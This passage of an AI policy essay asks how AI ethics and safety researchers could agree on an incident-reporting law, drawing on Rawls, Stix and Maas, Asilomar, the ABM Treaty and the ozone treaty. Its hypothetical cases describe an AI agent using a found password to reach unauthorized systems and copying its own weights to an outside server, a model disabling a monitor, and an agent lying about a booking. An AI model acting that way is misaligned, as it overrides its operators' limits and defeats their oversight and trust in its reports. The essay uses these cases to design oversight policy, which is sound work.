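Still, the story is weaker evidence than it appears. The Catholic Herald credits Maritain with contributing to the drafting, but the historian Samuel Moyn says in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights* that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, although he talked a lot about its principles. The Declaration was also easier to agree on than a law would have been, because it was not a binding treaty and its broad wording left governments free to disagree about what each right required. Even so,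 eight countries abstained. The supporters of the reporting bill cannot leave as much open, because a company's lawyer has to decide within fifteen days whether an event is a "serious incident", and that term gives little guidance.

### Why some agreements outlast a change of power

A reporting law also has to survive elections, budget cuts and changes in which group influences the government. The philosopher John Rawls (1987) studied this problem for whole societies in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*. He asked how a free society could stay united and stable from one generation to the next when its people hold incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He called this disagreement the fact of pluralism, and held that it would persist and that a government could make everyone accept a single doctrine only by oppression.

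Rawls's answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different doctrines support the same political conception of justice, each for their own reasons. A political conception of justice is a set of moral principles for a society's main institutions, not a complete guide to life. In Rawls's model case, three people support the same constitutional liberties. A religious believer supports them because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill derives them from a general moral theory. A third person has no overarching theory but thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

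Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, using the example of a treaty between rival states. Negotiators design the treaty so that neither state gains by breaking it, but each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have been a modus vivendi. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other. In an overlapping consensus, people support the shared principles for moral reasons of their own, so they keep supporting them even if their own side becomes dominant.

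The same test works for the reporting bill. Suppose the ethics group cares only about reports of harm to people, but accepts a clause on dangerous behaviour inside laboratories in exchange for the safety group's support. After the next election, its allies run the government and could rewrite the law. If the group would then delete the clause, the agreement was a modus vivendi, but if it would keep the clause for reasons of its own, the agreement is closer to an overlapping consensus. The term doesn't fit exactly, because Rawls was writing about the basic rights and institutions of a constitutional democracy. He expected many policy questions to remain in dispute, and gave the use of nuclear weapons as an example.

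Rawls also doubted that every doctrine could join such a consensus. He thought utilitarianism quite possibly could not, because restricting some people's liberties might be the best way to increase total welfare. Bristow and colleagues found that AI safety research is mostly utilitarian in outlook. A strict utilitarian who considers extinction the greatest danger would defend the public record of everyday harms only until she could trade it for something more valuable, so the ethics group would have some reason to be wary of her as a partner. Rawls hoped, though, that utilitarians could take part indirectly, by supporting rights as a means to the greatest welfare.

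Rawls thought agreement is easier because few people apply a moral theory strictly, and most people's doctrines are loose enough to fit many political arrangements. People may accept a rule reluctantly at first, come to value what it achieves, and later revise their doctrine if they notice a conflict. In this way a modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus. But Rawls expected the change to take generations, and people who think strong AGI is a few years away do not believe they have that long.

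Rawls also argued that an agreement on principles of justice is "worthless" unless people agree on guidelines for enquiry and rules for assessing evidence, because otherwise they have no agreed way to tell whether an institution satisfies the principles. He recommended relying on common sense and on scientific conclusions that are not controversial. This is difficult for AI because much of the relevant science is controversial. If a model switches off a monitoring program, one engineer may call it an ordinary bug and another an attempt to escape. The supporters of the reporting bill therefore have to agree on who will decide what happened, and on what evidence.

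Rawls and Sunstein give different advice about where to look for agreement. Rawls thought that pluralism forces political philosophers to offer abstract conceptions of justice, while Sunstein's judges turn to particulars. They differ partly because Rawls is writing about constitutions, which have to be general, and Sunstein about courts, which have to decide particular cases. A reporting law falls between the two, because its supporters need a list of events concrete enough for a company to follow and a shared principle for handling events not on the list.

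### A proposal for AI policy

In an incompletely theorized agreement, people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this idea to the supposed division between AI researchers who focus on near-term issues and those who focus on long-term ones. They described the division as fuzzy, but feared that researchers who believed in it might make it real.

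Stix and Maas think people can set a theoretical dispute aside when two conditions hold. First, the dispute must look fairly intractable, either because nothing is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time and capacity to reason it through. Second, they must urgently need to deal with some shared practical issue. Stix and Maas apply this to scientific uncertainty as well as to moral philosophy, especially where nobody knows how to get the information that would settle a question.

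The dispute over extinction fits the first condition, intractability, well, because eight weeks of paid argument in 2023 did little to resolve it. Urgency is less clearly met, because people disagree about that too. The ethics group can point to families who are suffering harm now, and the safety group can argue that a warning system is useless unless it exists before the danger does. But someone who expects AI to change society over decades might prefer to wait and write a better law. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes both urgency and intractability, and that others may contest either. Anyone who recommends an incompletely theorized agreement has therefore taken a side on one of the questions that divide the groups.

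Stix and Maas also think that people often exaggerate the conflict between near-term and long-term priorities. They argue that problems such as surveillance and job automation could grow as AI improves and could leave society more vulnerable to later dangers. This gives a safety researcher a reason to work on them even if she expects larger events to outweigh their direct effects. They also argue that existing rules, even imperfect ones, are often the best tools available when a new problem appears suddenly, so today's rules might matter even if future AI systems or politics are very different. An office that spent its first years on reports about hiring software would at least have trained staff, legal powers and contacts at the companies when a more dangerous system arrived.

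Stix and Maas propose four areas for agreement. The first is norms for publishing research that people could misuse. Some researchers would support caution because they fear crime, misinformation or the abuse of vulnerable people, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced systems. The second is the global regulation of military AI, where activists and lawyers with near-term and long-term concerns had already worked together for years. The third is policies against AI-enabled disinformation, since both groups need a public that can make informed decisions. The fourth is protection from organisations that use AI to control what people see and believe. A near-term researcher may object to such control as surveillance and manipulation, while a long-term researcher may worry about "value lock-in", where one generation or group uses technology to preserve its values indefinitely.

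Incident reporting is not among the four, but Stix and Maas suggest joint research that would help design it. For example, they want to know whether companies correct a faulty product after someone publicly names it. If companies do, the reporting office could achieve a lot by only publishing the reports it receives; otherwise, it would need the power to fine them.

Stix and Maas expect several benefits from such agreements. The public would be less confused, and policymakers would receive integrated proposals from an epistemic community, a network of experts whom they treat as an authority. Policymakers could also deal better with problems that recur in different forms in healthcare, content moderation and the military. Finally, rules would stay useful for longer because they would not depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. This last benefit is the most convincing one for incident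 reporting. If AI improves slowly, the office will mostly receive reports of accidents and wrongful refusals. Faster progress would change what gets reported, but a well-drafted law could still cover it.

### Does a united front have more influence?

The proposal assumes that a community influences policy significantly more when it is united than when it is split into subgroups. Stix and Maas argue that groups competing for policymakers' attention can damage one another's credibility, until policymakers treat them all as interest groups. They also warn that the chance to shape AI policy will shrink as the public and industry become fixed in their positions, and that people with a narrower agenda might organise faster. Their evidence comes from three historical cases, in nanotechnology, genetic engineering and missile defence. They say the effect of divisions within AI policy itself was still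 hard to establish.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a legislator who hears two experts contradict each other has an easy excuse to do nothing, and a company that opposed the reporting bill would readily quote one group against the other.

But people who reach an incompletely theorized agreement do not form an epistemic community in the usual sense, because members of an epistemic community share beliefs about causes as well as policy aims. If a legislator asks supporters of the reporting bill what they are afraid of, she will get two different answers. Both groups believe that companies hide failures, so they can speak as one body of experts on that point, but they are a coalition on most others.

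Groups that usually oppose each other may well be more persuasive together than groups that always agree, because their joint support gives a legislator reason to think that the case for a bill does not depend on the disputed beliefs of either. Ball and Kokotajlo's transparency plan had this advantage, since they were open about their disagreement over SB 1047. This influence depends on the groups staying visibly separate. Stix and Maas would probably accept this, as they do not want the communities to merge fully and consider diversity generally good for a science.

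A joint bill usually gives each group less of what it wants than its own bill would. Suppose the safety group thinks its preferred bill would be worth 100 points but has only a 10% chance of passing, which gives an expected value of 10. A joint bill that leaves out most reports from laboratories might be worth 40 points to the group, so it is the better choice only if its chance of passing is above 25%. The less likely a group is to win alone, the more it should be willing to compromise, and a group with no chance alone should accept almost any joint bill that does some good. This calculation ignores later effects, and a weak law could make a stronger one easier or harder to pass.

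The effect of unity is hard to measure from the record of bills that pass. Broad coalitions tend to form around proposals that are already popular, some of which would have passed anyway. Opponents can unite too, and two groups of researchers who agree may still lose to an industry with more money. Unity probably matters most when a public quarrel would give legislators a reason to drop a bill, and least when stronger interests decide the outcome.

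### A near miss that harmed nobody

Suppose the reporting bill has become law. Its supporters agree on much of it. Both groups want a legal duty with a deadline, an office independent of the industry, and penalties for concealment. Both also want a report when an AI system causes a death or shuts down a hospital's computers. The ethics group wants to hold someone responsible for the harm, and the safety group wants to know whether the system acted against its instructions, but the same form can serve both purposes.

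Suppose an AI company uses an unreleased model as an agent in a research run to speed up some training code. The agent finds a password in an old file and uses it to enter a part of the company's network it isn't authorized to access. It starts copying its own model files to an outside server, but an engineer notices the traffic and stops it within minutes. No customer has lost money or data, and nobody outside the company knows.

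The safety group would consider this the most important kind of report the office could receive, because they supported the law in order to hear about such events while they are still harmless. The ethics group supported it so that companies would answer to the people they harm, and this event harmed no one. Some of its members would still want a report, because they distrust any powerful company that investigates itself in private. Others would apply the distraction argument to the office's budget, objecting that it has only a few investigators and that families would be waiting to hear about their disability payments during the month spent on this event.

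Whether the company must report depends on wording that the groups may not have discussed very carefully. If the law covers only events that "caused serious harm", the company need not report. If it covers events that "caused or could have caused serious harm", the duty depends on what might have happened next. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is a real possibility will say the copy could have kept running where nobody could reach it, while someone who thinks this is negligibly likely will say the company would have lost some files. The groups set this factual dispute aside to pass the law, and now an official has to take a side in it to decide whether the company broke the law.

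Stix and Maas foresaw this kind of problem. They concede that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because people who bypass the underlying dispute may not know what their agreement covers until a new case arrives. The faster AI changes, the sooner one is likely to arrive. Stix and Maas also call these agreements a stopgap, and warn that groups that settle early on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both to prefer another. In this example, more discussion might have produced two separate duties, one for harm to people and one for dangerous behaviour by AI systems, each with its own investigators.

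A series of partial agreements may be more than a stopgap. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that people who disagree about how to make progress can use incompletely theorized agreements to improve society over time, as long as they do not expect a complete theory of the ideal. Berg also warns that reform without any ideal faces the problem of second best, which is that fixing one fault in an imperfect system can make the whole system worse. For example, a duty to report near misses might lead a company to monitor its research runs less closely so that it has fewer to report. The groups would then need a further agreement on how much monitoring to require.

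Stix and Maas also concede that such agreements can be too vague. A careless one may amount to only a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything in particular. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because the groups would have stopped debating their principles without getting a policy. Their example of something concrete is a certification scheme with specified safety tests. By that standard, the Universal Declaration, which they cite as an achievement of incompletely theorized agreement, is an odd model for AI policy. A duty to report "serious incidents" is also vaguer than its supporters may realise.

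They could improve the clause by following Sunstein's judges and naming specific events. The law might require a report whenever an AI system gains access that its operator did not authorise, or disables a monitoring tool, even if no one is harmed. The ethics group may find its own reason to accept this, since a company that cannot keep an agent out of its network may also be unable to protect its customers' records. In that case the clause passes Rawls's test, and would probably survive under a government friendlier to the ethics group. If the ethics group finds no such reason, the safety group will have to offer something in return for its support, and should expect to defend the clause every time the legislature cuts the office's budget.

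The groups' reasons also lead to different views on secrecy. A confidential report does little for an injured family, so the ethics group wants reports to be public. The safety group may prefer to keep some details secret, because a description of how the agent got out could help someone repeat it, and because engineers may speak more openly in private. This difference is easier to accommodate, since the office could publish reports of harm to people and the number of near misses each company reports, but keep the details of those near misses confidential.

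The groups could find many of these problems before the vote by going through about twenty invented incidents together and saying whether the company should have to report each one. Nobody would have to explain an answer, so Maritain's condition would still hold, but the groups would learn where they disagree while they could still change the wording.

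## Did earlier scientific communities manage such agreements?

Stix and Maas support their case for a united front with three episodes from other fields. Molecular biologists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975, and arms control experts supplied the ideas behind a 1972 missile treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, by their account, missed a chance to shape policy. These cases are weaker support than they first appear. The 1987 ozone treaty is probably a better model for people who disagree about the evidence.

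### The biologists at Asilomar

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the biologists' alarm to the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor called Berg to object, and Mertz dropped the plan. Two years later other researchers, including another of Berg's students, showed that bacteria could copy genes from a frog. Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, had become fairly easy to make.

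In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the recombinant DNA experiments that most worried the group until an international meeting could discuss them. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, although it dismayed many of them.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 attendees, 21 of them from the news media. The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, opposed making any declaration. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants debated it section by section and voted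 on the amended proposals by show of hands. Nearly all of them accepted the result.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, acknowledged that the participants assessed the risks differently, but wrote that "few, if any, believe that this methodology is free from any risk". They recommended that scientists make containment an essential part of every experiment's design, and that its strength match the estimated risk. They described four levels:

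| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth | Copying harmless DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened host bacteria | Copying unidentified stretches of DNA from mammals |
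| High | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful drug |

The participants also agreed to defer a few experiments they considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying the genes for toxins.

This was very close to an incompletely theorized agreement. A biologist who feared an epidemic and one who thought the danger imaginary only had to agree on which kind of laboratory an experiment belonged in, not on how likely an epidemic was. Their agreement could also be temporary, since the organisers called the classifications interim and proposed annual meetings to reassess them.

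In mid-1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar scheme. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could control researchers by withholding support. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that NIH preferred guidelines to binding regulations partly because it could revise them more easily. NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. Berg and Singer wrote that by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that most of the work was unregulated.

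Compliance became harder once money was involved. In early 1977 a researcher racing to copy the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's laboratory kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach before destroying them. The company Genentech avoided the restrictions on natural genes by building an artificial insulin gene, and won the race.

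### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that one working group still wanted the final statement to demand a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The organisers dropped the demand, and Baltimore explained that people were divided over whether it raised a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry. Berg then offered a vaguer sentence, that scientists should not do certain experiments with the containment available at the time, and nearly everyone accepted it.

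The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA, and a stronger statement from the biologists would hardly have stopped it. But the organisers also lacked useful knowledge. After the conference, an American arms control official told David Baltimore that new weapons of this kind were already covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American weapons programme, could have explained the subject, but he did not attend.

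The people who wanted to discuss ethics and power were missing too. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed talking about eugenics and about who controls research, but did not invite him. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, which sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation. Nobody from the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, said that putting one left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

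Berg and Singer defend the narrow agenda as deliberate. The participants had less than four days, and they thought it premature to discuss applications that were still speculative. The narrow agenda was a reasonable way to get an agreement, because participants who first had to settle the ethics of changing human beings might not have approved any laboratory rules.

But the excluded questions came up again. Critics of the Asilomar model argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the scientists planned for accidental escapes but did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. Genetically modified crops later led to boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." A broader meeting might not have prevented the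 dispute over crops, but it would have given some warning.

Public involvement also did less damage than many scientists feared. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes the case of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research. In the summer of 1976 the city council stopped all such research for three months and asked a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to study the risks. The board recommended more safeguards than NIH required, and the research went ahead. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules, and the region had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Companies had come to value local rules because the rules made it easier to predict what a town would allow.

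Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" after the Asilomar conference. The conference is a good precedent for agreement among specialists who estimate a risk differently, but a poor one for agreement between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, because the scientists who most resembled today's ethics community did not attend.

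### The arms controllers and the ABM Treaty

The idea of an epistemic community comes from political science, and its best-known definition is in Peter Haas's introduction to a 1992 special issue of the journal International Organization. Members of such a community share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and policy aims. Governments turn to these experts when a problem is too uncertain or technical for officials to know where their own interests lie. The experts then gain influence by defining the problem and advising negotiators.

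One of the cases in that issue was missile defence. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. A group of American scientists and strategists argued that both countries would be safer without them. Each side refrained from attacking because the other could still retaliate. But a country with ABMs might expect to survive if it struck first and then shot down the few missiles its enemy had left. Its enemy would build more missiles to be sure that some got through. ABMs would therefore speed up the arms race and make a crisis more dangerous.

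Nobody could test this theory, because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders relied on the experts' abstract models for this reason. In his account, the American government adopted the models as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each. They promised not to build a nationwide defence, or to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side could check on the other by satellite, since missile defence needs large radars that take years to build. A joint commission handled doubts about compliance.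 Its tasks, as reproduced in *Arms Control Discourse*, also included considering changes in the strategic situation and proposals to amend the treaty.

The two governments left most of the arms race out of the treaty. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries added thousands. China and the other nuclear powers were not parties.

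The treaty lasted thirty years. It survived Ronald Reagan's plan for defences in space and a Soviet radar that Moscow eventually admitted was a violation. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the main threat now came from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The United States left in June 2002. The treaty had been a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, because one side kept it only until the balance of power changed. The experts had persuaded an earlier generation of officials that missile defence was dangerous, but the officials of 2001 did not accept this.

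Adler's study is somewhat encouraging for people who want a coalition on AI. He suggests that the arms control community was "an aggregation of several factions" that shared common ground against rivals. It did not need to be very united, and it did not represent the whole profession, since the physicist Edward Teller and other prominent experts supported missile defence. But its factions shared a theory of how defences could cause a war, while the AI safety and AI ethics communities share no theory of comparable importance.

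Public and political opposition also helped the experts. Residents near the planned American sites protested, many people doubted that the system would work, and in August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. Adler and Haas conclude in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (1992) that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create.

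### The quarrel over nanotechnology

Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s with the idea of molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might multiply out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought such assemblers were impossible because their fingers would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms in place. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published a bitter exchange between them, in which Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children.

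Stix and Maas cite scholars who argue that media coverage turned ambiguous uncertainties into a dispute between two irreconcilable camps. They think the field missed an opportunity to promote political engagement with the responsible development of the technology.

If influence is measured by funding, however, the field did very well. Two days after that issue's date, Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Congress had written the law before the exchange appeared, but Smalley had been attacking Drexler's idea in print since 2001. Work on nearer dangers also continued, and in July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals. A calmer field might have achieved more on safety, but there is no way to test this.

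The quarrel mainly hurt Drexler, whose version of nanotechnology lost its place in the research programme. Smalley had a reason to quarrel, since he feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against the whole field. Their case counts against the argument that everyone gains from unity. A group of AI researchers with better access to government might also decide that it would gain more by disowning the other group than by cooperating with it.

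### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Researchers had not established the cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987, but the governments still agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and freeze their use of three related chemicals.

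The parties to the Montreal Protocol could act on incomplete evidence because they had agreed on how to revise their decisions. The treaty requires expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a qualified majority can adopt a change that binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

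Within months of the signing, measurements tied the Antarctic hole to chlorine from CFCs. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. China and India stayed out at first because they expected to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. They joined after the parties created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries with the costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, which is still in force. Its main omission was hydrofluorocarbons, which many companies adopted as substitutes. They spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the parties did not agree to limit them until 2016.

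The biologists of Asilomar began with strict rules and later loosened them, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened limits that were modest at first. A procedure that allows revision in either direction suits people with opposed forecasts, because each side can accept rules it considers too strict or too weak if it expects the evidence to change them. Both sides must trust the people who will review the evidence, and the review has to come soon enough to matter. Four years between assessments was tolerable for the ozone layer but would be a very long time in AI.

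### Did unity bring the influence?

Stix and Maas chose two cases in which experts cooperated and had influence, and one in which they quarrelled and supposedly lost it. To test the claim, we would also need cases in which united experts failed and divided experts succeeded, and both are easy to find. Many of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb wanted international control of nuclear energy, but the American plan for it failed in 1946. In the early 1960s, whaling governments delayed deep cuts in catches that their own scientific advisers had recommended. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines American and Russian programmes of the 1990s, many of which eventually faltered despite support from a network of scientists and strategists much like Adler's. The missile defence debate divided experts but still produced a treaty.

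The causes are also hard to separate. The National Cancer Institute and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the Asilomar conference, so the biologists were advising US government officials who already wanted an answer. The biologists were also asking to continue their own work under rules they had written, and permission for that is easier to obtain than restrictions on someone else's business. In the ozone case, the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the largest producer, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes.

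Asilomar is the strongest evidence that unity helps, because NIH adopted much of the scientists' scheme over the objections of critics at its public hearing. But the cases together suggest that experts have most influence when they offer a workable plan to officials who are already looking for one. Agreement helps experts write that plan, but agreement among a few factions on one question can be enough.

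### Conditions that AI lacks

The successful agreements all needed the cooperation of relatively few people. Many of the world's recombinant DNA experts could meet in one conference centre, two governments controlled nearly all the relevant missiles, and a small number of companies made most of the CFCs. Agreement is harder in AI in this respect, since Roytburg and Miller found many thousands of authors in AI safety and ethics alone. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a rule for those companies could be more like the ozone treaty than a rule for all AI research would be.

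Commercial pressure is a more serious difference. There was little money in recombinant DNA in early 1975, although Stanford had applied for a patent three months before Asilomar. According to Yi, Berg worried that publicity about the application might derail the discussion of safety. AI companies are already competing for customers and investment, so their situation is closer to the insulin race of 1977 than to Asilomar. The ozone case shows that an industry can accept limits on a valuable product, but DuPont had something else to sell. A company that gives up its most capable model has no obvious replacement.

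The earlier agreements could also be enforced. NIH could withhold grants, the superpowers could watch each other's radars, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so no public funder can control it by withholding money as NIH could. Outsiders can see a large data centre from the air, but not what the models inside it can do.

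Finally, the experts in the successful cases could agree on how the harm would happen or expect experiments to show it fairly soon. Biologists could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and atmospheric chemists could measure chlorine over Antarctica. AI researchers can run similar tests on some questions, such as whether a model discriminates or disobeys its operators, but no comparable test would settle whether a much more capable system could be kept under control. The United Nations established an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, but a panel can report only the evidence that exists.

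## Which policies make sense under both short and long timelines?

Governments can look for policies that would be worth having whether strong AGI arrives soon or not. In November 2025, some of the best-known people on the two sides of the timelines dispute published a list of such policies together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, while Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it more likely than not that companies would automate AI research and build superintelligence within ten years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points that both sides accept, of which five are forecasts and six concern policy.

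A policy that does good on any timeline can attract people whom an incompletely theorized agreement would leave out. For example, a legislator who doesn't know which forecast to believe may not share any of the supporters' reasons, but she can still vote for a policy that would help whether timelines are short or long.

### How the two sides wrote the essay

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discussed why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and that of Kokotajlo's team in AI 2027. In their theory, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. They also think that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so the systems cannot overcome them by improving their own design. Kokotajlo's team thinks a superintelligence could overcome such limits, for example by influencing officials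 to cut red tape. Picking a date halfway between the two forecasts would not help, because neither theory supports such a date.

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Larsen, Kapoor and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini set the theories aside and looked for overlap in their views. In July 2025 they had attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, where they spent two days trying to find strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations there and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

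This task was easier than the one the Forecasting Research Institute set its participants in 2023, because nobody had to change an estimate. The two sides were also already on good terms. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project argued against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* but called the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Both groups already supported transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

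The authors also recorded differences that remained behind most of the eleven points:

| | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | The AI 2027 authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2 | Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take a slow process of learning from real-world use; the others expect rapid progress once AI automates AI research |
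| 3 | AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| 4 | In 2029 AI may still fail at tasks as simple as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | The AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely" |
| 5 | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | The AI 2027 authors expect something far more important to follow quickly |
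| 6 | Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other forms of control would work on superhuman systems |
| 7 | Current AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems | The AI 2027 authors might allow it one day, after rigorous evidence of safety |
| 8 | Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | None recorded |
| 9 | Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing | None recorded |
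| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None recorded |
| 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether anything outside the laboratory would slow it down |

An intelligence explosion is a rapid gain in capability that might follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

In the seven months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not give a year. Kokotajlo's team tried to get one from them, and guessed from an analogy in Narayanan and Kapoor's work that they might have 50 to 100 years in mind. The agreement on point 4 was a little lucky, because Kokotajlo's old median of 2028 would have ruled it out.

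### What the shared policies would do

Point 8 repeats much of the plan that Ball and Kokotajlo published in 2024, including safety cases and whistleblower protection. The main addition is independent audits of each system, which would take place regularly during training and again at the end. Point 8 also includes safe harbours, which would let outside researchers study the models without fear of legal action.

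Audits would be useful on either timeline. If AI remains a normal technology for decades, auditors will mostly find products that work less well than their makers believe. If a company is about to automate its own research, an auditor who visits during training may be one of the few outsiders who finds out. An audit done only before release would catch the underperforming products but could come too late to reveal the automated research, because the company might use the model for research long before selling it.

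The rule against giving AI control covers data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor can support it because present systems fail in ways that no competent person would. Their example is an AI agent that gets distracted, fails to book a flight and then lies about having booked it. AI 2027 is more concerned with a misaligned system that people have given enough power to cause a catastrophe.

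Point 11 is the biggest concession for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they doubt that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. They expect outside bottlenecks, such as the need for real-world data, to slow it down. But they accept that they could be wrong, and a footnote to the essay quotes their admission that this would be more likely if AI systems achieved recursive self-improvement. If a company kept that secret, nobody outside it would notice. So both sides want companies to tell the public about capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, safety incidents and the results of relevant tests.

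Agreement has not been enough to produce a federal law. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours, even though people on both sides wanted all three. Some states had already acted.

### Halts, the spread of models, and resilience

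The eleven points do not include slowing AI down, which later became one side's main cause. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team described it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, suggests that the United States might start slowing down alone. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

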